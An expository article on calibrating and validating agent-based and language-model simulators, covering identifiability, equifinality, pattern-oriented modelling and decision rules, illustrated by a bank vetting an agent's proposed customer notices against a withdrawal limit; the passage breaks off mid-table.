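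Most simulators are hard to fit because they have no formula for the likelihood. Approximate Bayesian computation gets round this by drawing parameter values from the prior, running the simulator, and keeping the values only if the output falls within a set distance of the data. The kept values approximate the posterior distribution. A tight limit rejects nearly every run, but loosening it too far returns something close to the prior. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018), in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, warn that such shortcuts can involve approximations severe enough to affect the estimates.

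Another way to reduce computation is to train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that uses the parameter values to predict the distance. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, started with a search that simulates 50 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or 2,500 in all. They then used a surrogate to rank the candidates in every round after the first, and simulated only the better half. This reduced the number of simulated candidates to 50 + 49 × 25 = 1,275. Each candidate needed 20 runs, so the surrogate saved 24,500 runs.

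On a model of asset traders, this reduced computing time by 37% on average. The best of the 40 combinations with a surrogate also had 20% less error than the best without one, and 64% less on a model of economic growth. But the best of 40 tries will often look good by luck, and there was no statistically significant average gain in accuracy on either model. The best combination also differed between the two models, so these results don't show which one to use on a third.

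Luck in the data also matters. Habtemariam and Lee ran their winning method for the trader model five times, each time from a fresh start and with new data generated from the same true values. The errors were 0.09, 0.11, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.09. The bank has only one dataset from last spring and can't tell whether it is one of the informative ones.

| Method | What it costs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
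| Simulated minimum distance | Several runs for every candidate; 2,500 candidates in Habtemariam and Lee's standard search | One best set of values |
| Bayesian estimation | A usable likelihood; 150,000 steps for Srikrishnan and Keller's four parameters | A probability distribution |
| Approximate Bayesian computation | Many discarded runs and a choice of limit | An approximate distribution |
| Surrogate-assisted search | About half the candidates, plus the training of the surrogate | One best set of values |

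### What the data cannot separate

Even a perfect search can fail to find the right values. Suppose that someone with an infectious disease meets 10 people a day and has a 0.03 chance of infecting each, which makes 0.3 infections a day on average. Six contacts a day with a 0.05 chance of infecting each also make 0.3. Average case counts depend only on the product of the two numbers, so they can't show which pair is right, however many counts are collected. Values are called non-identifiable when the available data can't single them out, even in principle.

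This is harmless for some plans. If a plan halves everybody's contacts, both versions forecast 0.15 infections a day. But if a plan limits everybody to six contacts a day, the 10-contact version forecasts a fall to 0.18 and the six-contact version forecasts no change. More case counts wouldn't show which version is right, but contact diaries from a few hundred people probably would.

More detailed records may help only in theory. Tracing every infection to its source would show that a carrier infects nobody on 73.7% of days in the 10-contact version and on 73.5% in the other. With these records, the values are structurally identifiable, meaning that unlimited perfect data would separate them, but they are not practically identifiable because it would take well over 100,000 traced days to detect the difference.

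Bai, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Calibration of Multi-Agent Simulation Models from Output Series with Bayesian Optimization*, met the same problem in a simulated stock market. With two unknown parameters, the values that fit the data were close to the true ones, but with six, a change in the number of traders of one type could be offset by a change in how often each arrived, since a few busy traders send in the same stream of orders as many occasional ones. The researchers kept every set of values whose output a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the data, and used all of them in later estimates. A bank that did this would get a range of forecasts for its notice.

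Di Molfetta (2016), in *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, repeats a list of four ways identification can fail. Several sets of parameter values may tie for the best fit. A parameter may have no effect on the distance between the simulator's output and the data. Two parameters may matter only in combination, as contacts and risk do. Finally, the distance may have a single lowest point but be nearly flat around it. Better data can help with the last problem, but the other three come from how the model is built.

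### An experiment with a known answer

With real data, nobody can check whether a calibration has found the right parameter values, because the true values are unknown. Srikrishnan and Keller therefore ran a perfect-model experiment, in which they generated data from a model whose parameter values they had chosen, then tried to recover those values from the data.

Their model simulates households that may abandon their homes beside a river that floods. Each year, a household leaves with probability

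$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 r + \beta_2 v)}}$$

where *r* is the frequency of floods at the home over the past ten years and *v* is the share of neighbouring plots that stand empty. The parameter *β₀* sets the basic tendency to leave, *β₁* the effect of floods and *β₂* the effect of empty plots nearby. A fourth parameter, *α*, is the yearly chance that somebody moves into an empty home. The true values were −6, 20, 4 and 0.01.

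With these values, a household with no floods and no empty plots around it has a 0.25% chance of leaving in a given year. One flood in ten years raises that to 1.8%, and so does having half the neighbouring plots empty, because 20 × 0.1 and 4 × 0.5 both add 2 to the sum. If a street has flooded once and half emptied, we have to estimate from the data how much each contributed to the next departure.

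Srikrishnan and Keller tried records of 10, 25 and 50 years, covering 25, 50 or 100 plots. Some records listed which plots were empty each year, and others gave only the total. With 25 plots, even 50 years of data was not enough to pin down the four parameters. Adding plots generally helped more than adding years. A simpler version of the model, without the effect of neighbours, has three parameters and needed less data.

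The totals were much less informative than the plot-by-plot records. After 50 years of totals for 100 plots, the estimated effect of floods had hardly moved from the prior, which was centred on 19. The estimate was close to the true value of 20 only because the prior was already close. In a real calibration, where the true value is unknown, a narrow prior can make an uninformative dataset appear to have produced a precise answer.

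Plot-by-plot records for the same 50 years narrowed the estimates considerably, but the resulting distribution gave the true values a fairly low probability. Srikrishnan and Keller attribute this partly to chance, because the same parameter values can produce very different histories and the calibration used only one. Higher estimates of the effect of floods also went with lower estimates of the effect of neighbours (correlation −0.66), so varying one parameter at a time would have missed how far the two could move together.

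Srikrishnan and Keller then asked whether the data could show that neighbours mattered at all. Plot-by-plot records for 50 or 100 plots gave at least strong evidence that they did, even after only 10 years, but totals gave essentially none. Daily withdrawal totals are therefore unlikely to show whether alarm spread between savers or each saver acted alone. The bank's records for each account should help, but the bank doesn't know which savers talk to each other, whereas Srikrishnan and Keller knew which plots were next to each other.

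Their setting was also unusually favourable, because one of the candidate models had produced the data. No model of real savers will be exactly right, so a poor fit may come from the wrong parameter values or the wrong rules.

### When more data helps

A longer record does not remove every error. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) studies a well-known model of how opinions spread. Everybody holds an opinion between −1 and 1, and at each step two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than a limit called the confidence bound, each moves towards the other by a fraction of the difference, called the convergence rate. With a bound of 0.25 and a rate of 0.1, people at 0.2 and 0.4 move to 0.22 and 0.38, while people at 0.2 and 0.5 do not change their opinions.

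Borile and colleagues gave themselves every starting opinion, every meeting, and whether each meeting changed the pair's minds, which is far better data than a bank could hope for. They used maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable. When only the confidence bound was unknown, the estimate had a small bias that vanished as the record grew. When only the convergence rate was unknown, the estimate stayed about 10–15% too high in records of up to 20,000 meetings.

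They think this is probably because only successful meetings carry information about the rate. A high rate makes opinions converge, which makes successful meetings more common, so the informative data are skewed towards high rates. When both parameters were unknown, some true values also led to what they call a "flat valley", along which quite different pairs of values fitted almost equally well. A modeller can look for such problems in advance by generating data from the simulator with known values and checking whether calibration recovers them.

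Adding a different kind of data can help when a longer record doesn't. In *Alleviating Non-identifiability*, Wang, Ren and Yang (2024) simulated a market with 250 traders and six parameters. They generated an hour of trading with known parameter values, then tried 10,000 combinations of values for two parameters that set how often traders place orders. When they matched only the price, many combinations came within the allowed distance of the generated data. Each series they added ruled out some of these, and only the true combination remained once they had matched the price, the volume traded, the price change and the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

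The number of candidates can fall quickly because each new series can rule out some of those that the others left. If every series rules out two-thirds of the remaining candidates, three series leave one in 27. But a series only helps if it adds new information. When Wang and colleagues added the price multiplied by 2 and by −2 as extra series, they ruled out no more candidates. They also defined the overall distance as the largest of the separate distances, so a close match on price couldn't make up for a poor match on volume.

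Bai and colleagues give an example in which two data series expose different errors. Their true market had 5,000 casual traders. The volume series was enough to rule out a market with 3,000, but the price series was not. When the simulator had 7,000, the volumes looked right and the error showed up only in the prices. For the bank, calls to the helpline and visits to branches would probably add more information than a second measure of withdrawals.

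Narrowing the candidates to one makes the method look stronger than it is, because the other four parameters were already set to their true values. In a harder test with all six parameters unknown, matching all six available series gave a better overall fit in 7 of 10 simulated markets than matching any single series. But the measure of fit was an average over those same six series, which favours matching them all. Even with a short list of candidates, the search may not find the right one.

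Sometimes there are few records to fit a simulator to. *FREIDA* (Oetker, Nespeca and Quax, 2023) turns interviews and case files into statements about how a system should behave, then scores the simulator on how well it satisfies them and fits any numerical data. It holds back some statements for validation. The paper applies this method to cocaine networks in the Netherlands, where data are scarce. Few banks have had a run, so an experienced branch manager's account of which customers come to withdraw their money first might be among the better evidence available.

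Fitting a simulator to data does not guarantee that it will respond correctly to a plan. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) points out that the usual calibration methods and distances do not explicitly consider the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system. Sending the notice is an intervention, so a simulator fitted to ordinary weeks may reproduce them well and still get the effect of the notice wrong. The simulator therefore needs validation even if it fits the data well.

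### Calibrating a language-model simulation

In a language-model simulation, how cautious the simulated savers are depends on the model's billions of numerical weights and on the prompt that describes the person to simulate, rather than on an adjustable withdrawal threshold. Calibration therefore means changing the prompt, the weights, or both. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) contrasts work by Park and colleagues, who simulated people by prompting alone, including 1,000 simulated people based on interviews, with Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments.

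A modeller can treat the prompt like any other parameter and reword it until the simulated withdrawals match the real ones. But this creates a new version of the contacts problem. To get 4% of savers to withdraw, the modeller could describe all of them as slightly nervous, or describe one in 25 as needing cash that week. Both prompts might match the total, but a reassuring notice would probably affect only the nervous savers.

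The search also takes a lot of computation. Suppose each run simulates 1,000 savers who each make one decision a day for four days. At 20 runs per candidate, testing the 1,275 candidates in Habtemariam and Lee's reduced search would require 102 million calls to the language model. In practice, a modeller will compare a handful of prompts and have little idea how many others would have fitted the data.

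The choice of language model matters before any fitting begins. Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and reason. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that this second stage makes the model's behaviour less like people's. *SimBench* (2025), which tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human behaviour, found a trade-off between standard alignment training and the ability to reproduce diverse opinions. The models did worse still when they simulated specific demographic groups. A helpful, even-tempered assistant may therefore be poor at simulating 400,000 savers, some of whom panic.

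Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, can repair part of this. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the same model's predictions before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model something general about how people respond.

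A bank is more likely to have a small pilot survey than 210 experiments. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, using an experiment on when people disclose information. Fine-tuning on a small human sample made the simulated answers more varied, closer to those of real subgroups, and more consistent between stated beliefs and actions. But even the best models failed to reproduce the original study's regression coefficients, which describe how strongly each factor is related to behaviour. Vetting depends on numbers like these because the bank needs to know how far the notice would change withdrawals, and a model can match the usual level of withdrawals without getting that change right.

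Fine-tuning also can't supply information that the human data lack. If people answered a questionnaire on their own, their answers are weak evidence of what they would do after seeing a friend withdraw. How many savers see the screenshot, and how many of them pass it on, remain ordinary parameters outside the language model. The modeller has to fit them to the bank's records, which may not show whether the screenshot reached many people and persuaded few or reached few and persuaded many.

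## When different simulators fit the data equally well

Equifinality matters for vetting because a plan can change the conditions that made two simulators agree about the past.

A small formula shows how this happens. Let *a* be the share of savers who withdraw for reasons of their own, and let *b* be the strength of imitation, so that every 100 withdrawals prompt another 100*b*. Those prompt more in turn, and the share who withdraw in the end is

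$$y = a + ab + ab^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

as long as *b* is below 1. Suppose that 12% of savers withdrew money last spring. In Model A, *a* is 0.12 and *b* is 0, so everybody acted alone. In Model B, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.75. Here 3% acted alone, 2.25% copied them, about 1.7% copied those, and so on, until the total reached 0.03/0.25 = 12%. Both models fit the record perfectly.

The agent now proposes to publish a live count of withdrawals on the bank's website, perhaps to show savers that most people are keeping their money in. Suppose that seeing this count raises *b* by 0.20. Model A then forecasts 0.12/0.80 = 15%, and Model B forecasts 0.03/0.05 = 60%. If the bank's safety limit is 20%, the plan passes under Model A but fails under Model B.

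Measuring the 12% more precisely wouldn't help, because every pair with *a* = 0.12(1 − *b*) fits it. Among these pairs, the forecast for the live count crosses 20% when *b* is 0.5. In this formula, *b* is also the fraction of all withdrawals that were due to imitation. The verdict therefore depends on whether imitation accounted for more than half of last spring's withdrawals, which can't be determined from the total.

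As with contacts and the risk of infection, the difference matters only for some plans. If the agent proposes a letter that cuts independent withdrawals by a third, A forecasts 0.08/1 = 8% and B forecasts 0.02/0.25 = 8%. A single check therefore can't establish that two simulators are interchangeable, because they may agree about a hundred letters and disagree about the first live count.

### Eighteen versions of one epidemic

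A model of a whole country had the same problem as this toy formula. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) simulated all 17 million inhabitants of the Netherlands during the first four weeks of COVID-19 there. They were unsure about the chance that an infected person develops symptoms (they tried 4 settings), the death rate (3), how often infection leads to immunity (4), and the chance of passing on the virus at a contact (9). These settings make 432 combinations.

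They first kept the 121 combinations that produced between 602 and 2,139 deaths, a wide range because the true number was uncertain. Daily admissions to intensive care were much better recorded, so they then rejected any combination that missed these by more than about 15 a day. Eighteen combinations passed both tests.

The simulators that fit the data gave estimates of 2.0% to 5.0% for the share of the population infected by 12 March, and 0.2% to about 5% for the share who would become immune as a result. Someone planning how to lift restrictions would want to know which estimates are right. Broadly, if the same deaths came from more infections, each infection is less deadly and immunity builds up sooner, so fewer deaths are still to come.

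Some of the ambiguity arose because two settings offset each other. A high chance of symptoms with a low chance of transmission fitted the records as well as the reverse. The assumption about immunity was harder to test because changing it barely affected deaths or admissions. Better data would have resolved some of the ambiguity. Koenen and colleagues calculated that a tighter range for deaths would leave 10 combinations, with at most 3% infected and between 1.3% and 2.8% immune.

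The number 18 depends on the cutoff for admissions, which the team chose by looking at graphs. A stricter cutoff would have kept fewer combinations. But they also varied only four quantities and held many other uncertain ones fixed, so they regard the spread they found as a minimum. They didn't run any policies through the 18 versions. The versions differ in their estimates of the state of the country before anybody acts, and every forecast of a policy would have to start from such an estimate.

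### Running each plan on every model that fits

One response is to keep a set of models that fit well instead of only the best one. *Assessing model equifinality for robust policy analysis in complex socio-environmental systems* (Williams, Guikema and colleagues, 2020) presents a calibration method that finds such a set with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm favours candidates both for fitting the data and for differing from one another. The resulting models may differ in their parameter values, their rules, or both. The modeller then runs every policy on all of them.

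Williams and colleagues tried this on an agent-based model of smallholder farming, which they used to compare policies for making farms more resilient. The policies' effects were consistent across the whole set of models. This is a stronger result than the same finding from one model, because it doesn't depend on having picked the right one.

For a later comparison of this kind, Williams et al. (2021), in *Let the farmer decide*, surveyed about 100 households at each of four places in Ethiopia where investors had acquired large areas of land. They built a model of 200 households, found six plausible calibrations, and compared three arrangements. In the first, a firm takes the land and hires labourers. In the second, households keep their land but have to grow a crop for the firm. In the third, they can choose whether to grow it. The researchers ran the model 30 times for each combination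 of 4,644 sets of conditions and six calibrations, about 836,000 runs in total.

When the firm took the land, food security changed by between −10% and +2%, depending on the conditions. Compulsory contracts raised it by up to 7% and voluntary ones by up to 14%. All six calibrations produced much the same pattern, so within this model the advantage of letting farmers choose doesn't depend on which calibration is right.

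The six calibrations are six settings of one set of rules, so their agreement holds only within this model. The model leaves out soil degradation, for example, which Williams et al. acknowledge contract farming might worsen. All six would miss that harm, however closely they agreed. Davis and Popper (2019), in *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems*, argue that analysts need to address uncertainty about the model itself as well as its inputs, and that policymakers have to demand this. The bank's compliance officer could reasonably ask for one simulator in which savers copy one another and another in which they respond separately to a rival's interest rate, rather than ten more settings of either.

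### Why a diverse set is not a sample

The modeller Ernesto Carrella welcomes the method in a blog post, *Genetic algorithms for under-identified models* (2020), but objects to how Williams and colleagues plotted their results. Their graphs show a median forecast with a band around it and cut off the most extreme predictions. The search picked the models for being different from one another, and nothing suggests that they are all equally likely to be correct, but a reader will take the median as the most likely outcome and the band as the range to expect.

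The live count shows how much this can matter. Suppose a modeller wants six versions of the bank's simulator, all matching the 12%, that range from Model A, which has no imitation, to Model B. The modeller could space them evenly by *b* or by 1/(1 − *b*), the total number of withdrawals each independent one leads to, counting itself, which runs from 1 in Model A to 4 in Model B.

| How the modeller spaces the six models | Forecasts for the live count | Median | Verdict at a 20% limit |
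|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly by *b*, from 0 to 0.75 | 15%, 16%, 17%, 19%, 24%, 60% | 17.8% | Pass |
| Evenly by 1/(1 − *b*), from 1 to 4 | 15%, 18%, 21%, 27%, 38%, 60% | 24.4% | Block |

Both sets of models fit the record exactly and cover the same range, and both spacings are natural choices. The verdict changes because the median depends on how many models are at each end of the range, which the modeller decided.

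Carrella sees three ways forward. The first is to add priors, which turn the set into a probability distribution. He is doubtful because this makes the set look representative without making it so, and because the priors may be hard to believe. In the bank's case, the live count has a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit under a prior spread evenly over *b*, and a two-in-three chance under one spread evenly over 1/(1 − *b*). A prior based on what happened at other banks would be more useful than either, if the bank could get the data.

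Alternatively, the modeller can sort the models into a few groups and treat each group as a scenario, without assigning probabilities. The bank would test the plan in one scenario where savers act alone and another where they copy each other. The last option is to trust only the results on which all the models agree. Carrella would prefer a method that turned the output of such a search into a representative sample, but he isn't sure one is possible.

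He also suggests that modellers choose which models to admit by stating beforehand how large an error is acceptable on each observation, rather than by adding up weighted errors, which can hide a bad miss on one of them. Koenen and colleagues set separate limits for deaths and admissions, but chose the admissions limit after looking at the results. For vetting, the limits should probably be set before anyone has seen a forecast for the plan. Otherwise, whoever wants the plan approved can tighten them until Model B is excluded.

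### Ruling models out with several patterns

Eliminating a wrong model is better than arguing about how much weight to give it. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) presented a strategy from ecology for doing this in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. In pattern-oriented modelling, a model has to reproduce several kinds of observation at once, preferably at different levels, such as the behaviour of individuals and the size of the population. Fewer wrong models can pass this test than can match a single kind of observation.

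Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, describe the steps. The modeller chooses the patterns and decides how closely the model must match them. To choose between rival rules for a behaviour, the modeller tests each in the full model and rejects any that fail a pattern. To select parameters, the modeller generates many parameter sets, runs the model with each, discards any that fail a pattern, and uses all the remaining sets to answer the original question.

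They studied the field vole, a small rodent whose numbers can rise and fall in cycles. Several mechanisms could produce these cycles, so the cycles alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The team used patterns from a Finnish field study, including equal numbers of males and females on day 90 of the year, 1.95 females for each male on day 200, and 75 females per hectare in the breeding season. The model had to match each of these to within 2%. They left out male density because it follows from the other figures and so would not have ruled anything out.

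The filter changed the simulated voles' behaviour. In the old model, a male could evict any younger male from his territory, while in the new one he had to be at least 30 days older. The final fit was generally very good, but the process was long and complicated, and the team often had to model the real surroundings closely. They also warn about over-fitting to patterns whose causes nobody recorded in detail. If an unrecorded cold spring reduced the number of voles, a modeller may alter the simulated voles' behaviour to produce the same drop.

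For the bank, the timing of the withdrawals is an obvious second pattern to check. If each round of imitation takes a day, Model B produces withdrawals of 3% on the first day, 2.25% on the second and about 1.7% on the third, while nothing in Model A would produce this gradual decline. But a defender of Model A could easily explain the decline by assuming that savers noticed the rival's interest rate on different days. The bank's records should show where the money went, which is a stricter test. Savers attracted by a better rate would have moved their money to the bank that offered it, while frightened savers would have moved theirs to several banks or taken cash.

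*Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* suggests a useful check, which is to show that wrong assumptions reproduce the important patterns badly. If a modeller switches off imitation in Model B and raises *a* to 12%, the total still fits, so the total doesn't support the imitation rule. But if the changed model no longer matches where the money went, that pattern does support the rule.

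Pattern-oriented modelling has limits even when the records are good. Matching more patterns often requires more detailed rules, and Srikrishnan and Keller found that even one extra mechanism can greatly increase the data needed for calibration. *Beyond Corroboration* points out that a model that passes every test may still produce the patterns differently from the real system.

The most serious limitation for vetting is that the plan may be new. No past record includes a live count, so the records can't show how much one would raise *b*. Suppose the bank rules out Model A by checking where the money went. It then has the right model, but its forecast still depends almost entirely on how much the count raises *b*, which nobody has measured. If the count raises *b* by 0.10, Model B forecasts 20%, exactly at the limit. If it raises *b* by 0.20, the forecast is 60%. Model A's forecast would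 have moved only from 13% to 15%.

### When nobody can read the mechanism

Anyone who reads the rules of Models A and B can see that only one contains imitation. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model simulations lose this advantage. In an ordinary agent-based model, modellers write down the rival mechanisms, so they can vary the parameters and reject the mechanisms that fail. Two language-model simulations could both produce 12%, one because its savers act alone and the other because its savers imitate, and nothing in the code would show the difference.

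Taillandier and colleagues conclude that a simulation can produce plausible totals even when its account of how people decide is badly wrong, and that nobody can test that account directly. Asking the simulated savers for their reasons doesn't solve this problem, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any decision. Taillandier and colleagues use the term "Fluency Fallacy" for the failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with fluent explanations.

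A modeller can experiment on the mechanism even though nobody can read it. Suppose the modeller tells the simulated savers that 2% of customers have withdrawn, then reruns the same morning and tells them 10%. If 4.5% withdraw in the first run and 10.5% in the second, withdrawals rose by 6 percentage points when the reported figure rose by 8, so this simulator has a *b* of 0.75 and behaves like Model B. This experiment is cheap with simulated customers, but with real ones it would be expensive and might alarm them.

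Taillandier and colleagues propose a similar test, though they don't report running it. The modeller replaces the simulated people with simpler ones who ignore each other but make each choice as often as the originals did. If the group's overall outcome stays the same, within a margin set beforehand, the original people's conversations probably contributed nothing to it.

Such tests measure how the simulator behaves in the conditions tested but don't explain why, so the result may not hold for a live count on a phone screen at midnight. They also don't answer the bank's main question, because a *b* of 0.75 describes the simulator, and the real savers may still be more like Model A.

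Equifinality also seems harder to detect in language-model simulations. With the formula, a modeller can write down every pair of values that fits, but no such list exists for prompts. Running the plan on several language models helps, but they have learned from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes about frightened savers. The claim that detection is harder rests on reasoning about how these simulations work, since Taillandier and colleagues offer no experiment that measures how much harder it is.

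### Getting one verdict from several forecasts

Even when both models fit the data equally well, someone still has to decide whether to allow the plan. The table below applies three rules to four plans, using Models A and B and the 20% limit. "Average" gives both models equal weight. "Worst case" uses the higher forecast. Under the rule in the last column, a plan is passed or blocked only if both models agree, and otherwise goes to a human.

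| Plan | Model A | Model B | Average | Worst case | Refer if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter that cuts independent withdrawals by a third | 8% | 8% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Notice that worries another 3% of savers | 15% | 24% | Pass (19.5%) | Block | Refer |
| Live count | 15% | 60% | Block (37.5%) | Block | Refer |
| Notice that worries another 10% of savers | 22% | 52% | Block (37%) | Block | Block |

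Averaging is the least suitable of these for a safety check. It passes the second plan although one of two equally good models forecasts a breach, and it gives 37.5% for the live count, which neither model predicts. Averaging also requires choosing weights. The live count would pass if Model B's weight were below one-ninth, but we can't tell from the records whether it should be, because both models fit them perfectly. Climate researchers have the same difficulty when they average the output of many models. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* describes the choice of weights there as problematic and proposes minimising the maximum regret instead.

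Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. Suppose a milder plan would gain the bank £2 million if Model A is right and lose it £500,000 if Model B is right. A worst-case rule rejects the plan, since doing nothing never loses money. The regret rule accepts it, because missing out on £2 million would be a larger regret than losing £500,000. The rule needs no weights, but it requires someone to put the benefits and harms in the same units, which is hard for a bank run.

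The worst-case rule avoids weights too, but its verdict depends entirely on the most alarming model in the set. A model with *a* = 0.0012 and *b* = 0.99 also reproduces the 12%. If a plan raises *b* in that model by even 0.01, the imitation never dies out and everybody withdraws. The rule would therefore block any plan that makes savers slightly more aware of one another, if it covered every model that fits. Somebody has to set a limit on how strong imitation could plausibly be, and if the evidence for that limit is poor, the verdict rests on a guess.

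With a single limit, a unanimity rule passes exactly the same plans as a worst-case rule, because if the highest forecast is under the limit, they all are. The rules differ only in what they block. Unanimity blocks a plan only when every model forecasts a breach, so plans on which the models disagree get no verdict and are the ones to refer.

The models' forecasts can also agree on a comparison when they differ on the level. Both models forecast more withdrawals with the live count than the 12% without it. If the count has little benefit, the bank can drop it without finding out which model is right. The consistent effects that Williams and colleagues found were agreements of this kind.

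Referral only helps if the human can do something the simulators couldn't, and a compliance officer doesn't know *b* either. A useful referral would give both forecasts, the assumption on which they differ, and the records that might show which is right, such as where last spring's money went. The officer could then check those records, or could ask the agent for a version of the plan for which the simulators give similar forecasts, perhaps a weekly figure published after a delay. If neither is possible, the officer would also be guessing, and referral would only add delay. It then seems sensible to hold the plan back when its worst forecast is a run on the bank.

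Even if a plan must pass in every model, a bad plan can still get through when all the models leave out the same thing. Adding near-copies makes the agreement look more impressive without making it any safer. The computing time is better spent searching for the model that makes the plan look worst while still fitting the records within the agreed errors. For the live count, with *b* capped at 0.75, that search finds Model B. If a determined search that can change the models' rules as well as their parameters finds no fitting model in which the plan looks bad, that is a stronger reason to pass the plan than agreement among six similar calibrations.

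## Designing a test of whether the simulator can compare plans

A search of this kind uses only records that the models already fit. The bank needs fresh evidence to find out whether any of the models can forecast the effect of a new notice. A simulator can pass several kinds of validation test and still be useless for comparing plans.

### From plausible output to the effect of a plan

The weakest test is to show experts the output and ask whether it looks right. An expert may notice a simulated saver who withdraws the same money twice, so the test can find faults. Passing it justifies further work on the simulator but very little trust in its forecasts, especially if a language model wrote the output, since these models are very good at producing plausible text. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls validation methods for language-model simulations "nascent". One of its examples is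 a study that interviewed simulated people and had human raters rank how believable they were.

Comparing the output with an expert's written answer is not much better. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for policy simulation that includes 20 policy problems with expert solutions. One of its measures is how closely the wording of a system's answer matches the reference text. But the opposite predictions "withdrawals will rise sharply on Thursday" and "withdrawals will fall sharply on Thursday" share five of their six words. The expert may also be wrong about what would happen.

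A stronger test is whether the simulator reproduces known patterns. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) describes a scale with four levels. A model at level 0 is a caricature of reality. Level 1 requires a qualitative match with patterns in the whole group, level 2 a numerical match with those patterns, and level 3 a numerical match with the behaviour of individuals. Economics and finance journals expect at least level 1. The bank's simulator would reach level 1 if withdrawals rose and then died away, and level 2 if it also got the daily totals right. It would reach level 3 only if the right kinds of saver withdrew on the right days.

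The result also depends on how the modeller measures the match. Fagiolo and colleagues report tests with 9 or 12 artificial processes, each of which generated the "real" data in turn. Comparing averages identified the true source in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the type of process, while comparing patterns of change over time identified it in 67% to 100%.

A simulator that reproduces the patterns is only a candidate explanation, because different mechanisms can produce the same patterns (equifinality). *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) gives the example of a 1982 model of economic growth that reproduces the paths of output, capital, labour and wages. Conventional growth models can reproduce them too, although they make very different assumptions about how firms behave.

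Forecasting unseen data is harder than fitting data used for calibration. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two in *Agent-Based Modelling of Social-Ecological Systems*, and add that the modeller should preferably not even know the test data while building the model. Otherwise the modeller can keep adjusting the rules until the simulator passes, which turns the test data into calibration data. Windrum and colleagues found that economists mostly used agent-based models to replicate past data and less often tested them on anything else. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review of language-model simulations, found that researchers still paid too little attention to validation.

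A simulator's accuracy on unseen data carries over only to situations that those data represent, as Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *How to keep it adequate*, a twelve-step protocol for validating agent-based models. Suppose the bank has always sent its notices at the end of the month, when withdrawals rise anyway because rents are due. A simulator that attributes the whole rise to the notice will forecast future month-ends correctly as long as the bank keeps sending notices then. It will be wrong about a notice in the middle of the month and about a month-end without a notice.

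The strongest test is to forecast an intervention's effect, carry it out, and compare the result with the forecast. Ideally, the bank would choose at random who gets the notice, so that recipients and non-recipients otherwise differ only by chance. If the simulator correctly forecasts the difference in outcomes between the two groups for many notices, the bank has good grounds for using it to compare similar notices.

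Fagiolo and colleagues describe a partial substitute for experiments when nobody can run them. The modeller estimates which variables drive which others in the real data, does the same for the simulated data, and checks whether the causal links agree. This check supports policy advice better than matching patterns does, but the causal links in the real data are also estimated without experiments.

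Schulze and colleagues think that independent prediction of a whole system is usually impossible, because researchers can't run controlled experiments, don't know what outside forces will act on the system, and can't wait decades for the result. They study systems such as farmland and forests together with the people who use them. A bank can more easily make such predictions about its ordinary notices, because their effects mostly appear within days. It doesn't have this advantage with bank runs, because it can't start one on purpose and may never see one.

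### Validity for a stated use

Troost and colleagues treat a model as valid only for a particular purpose, and illustrate this with a deliberately unrealistic model. The simulated farmers foresee the effects of climate change perfectly, respond in the best possible way, and help any neighbour who does badly. Real farmers are unlikely to do as well. The modeller can therefore conclude that real farmers would need help if even the simulated ones run short of food, but can't conclude that real farmers would do well just because the simulated ones do.

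In the same way, the bank could use a simulator in which savers never copy one another. If it forecasts that a notice would push withdrawals over the 20% limit, the bank has good reason to block the notice. A forecast of 15% is no reason to approve the notice, because savers copying one another could raise withdrawals further. The bank would still have to check that the simulator gives a best case, by looking for past notices after which fewer people withdrew than it forecast.

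Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, warn against validating a model for one purpose and then using it for another. Their main example is Schelling's model of segregation. The model refutes the assumption that segregation must come from strong prejudice by providing a counterexample. But it doesn't refer to anything measurable, so it can't reliably forecast what will happen in a real city.

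The protocol of Troost and colleagues therefore begins with the question the model will be used to answer and how accurate the answer must be. A temperature forecast within two degrees is accurate enough for choosing clothes. A comparison of policies only has to rank them correctly, while a study of poverty has to avoid classing poor households as non-poor. Vetting can involve either of the last two kinds of question. Choosing between two notices requires ranking them correctly, and blocking dangerous notices requires forecasts that fall on the right side of a limit.

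### Why the more accurate simulator can choose worse

Suppose two plans would do 10 and 12 units of harm, and the limit is 15. The bank tests two simulators on both plans.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Average error | Plan with the lower harm | Verdicts at a limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harm | 10 | 12 | | Plan 1 | Pass both |
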